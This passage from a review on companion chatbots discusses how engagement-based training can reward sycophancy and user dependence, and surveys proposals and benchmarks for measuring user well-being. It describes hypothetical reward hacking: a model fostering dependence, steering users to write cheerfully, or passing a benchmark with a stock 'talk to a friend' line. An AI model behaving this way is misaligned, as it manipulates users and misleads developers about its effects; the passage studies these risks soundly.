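*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, says that training on ratings of single replies favours replies that feel supportive at the time, even when disagreement would serve the user better. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this problem "alignment myopia" in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. In the British trial, warm chatbots lost so much of their early lead in engagement that a developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated users' lasting preference for them almost threefold.

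A longer time horizon isn't enough, though. Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, point out that designers of systems that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to measuring what they called long-term value, but usually measured it by whether people kept coming back. A companion chatbot trained that way could do well by making people dependent, since people also come back when they want a chatbot more but like it less.

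It would be better to train on what happens to users, but if someone feels worse after 300 conversations and a divorce, no one can tell which replies contributed. Randomised trials could help by varying one behaviour, such as how often a chatbot encourages people to see friends, and measuring well-being and social contact months later. If the behaviour helped, developers could reward it in training without waiting months to judge each reply. Mitchell and colleagues suggest turning long-term measures into either a score for the model to raise or a limit it must not cross.

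A limit on clinginess seems safer than a reward for users' apparent well-being. A model trained on that reward might learn to get users to *write* more cheerfully, which would be another form of social reward hacking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who don't mention distress may still feel it. The limit would be harder to exploit, though it would do less to make a companion actively helpful. Both papers are proposals, and neither reports training a companion this way.

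Researchers also need to consider who decides what is good for the user. Denton and colleagues say that developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. One reasonable starting point is to let adults set their own aims, such as calling a sister every week, and to judge the chatbot partly by whether they achieve them. This respects users' autonomy more than imposing a company's idea of a good life, though the chatbot may also influence the aims.

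### Testing the chatbot and testing the user

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, can already measure some of the relevant behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) contains 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, and classes each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Across the four models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, replies reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The models also differed in which sensitive topics they handled with more care.

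A benchmark that rewarded only boundaries would favour a chatbot that refuses to discuss loneliness. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to avoid this by testing whole conversations, in Chinese and English, for real support rather than apparent warmth. A good companion should challenge a user at the right times and hold off from offering solutions at others. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. This agrees with the poor results of companion apps in simulated crises, and suggests that an absorbing character is not a reliable sign of good support.

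Neither benchmark measures what happens to people who use the models. A model could learn to pass by adding "have you talked to a friend about this?" to every reply, which users would soon ignore. To test whether higher-scoring models are better for users, researchers could randomly assign people to models with high and low scores and compare how they are doing some months later. To test whether encouragement to see other people works, they would need to count how often users meet or call someone, not how often the chatbot suggests it.
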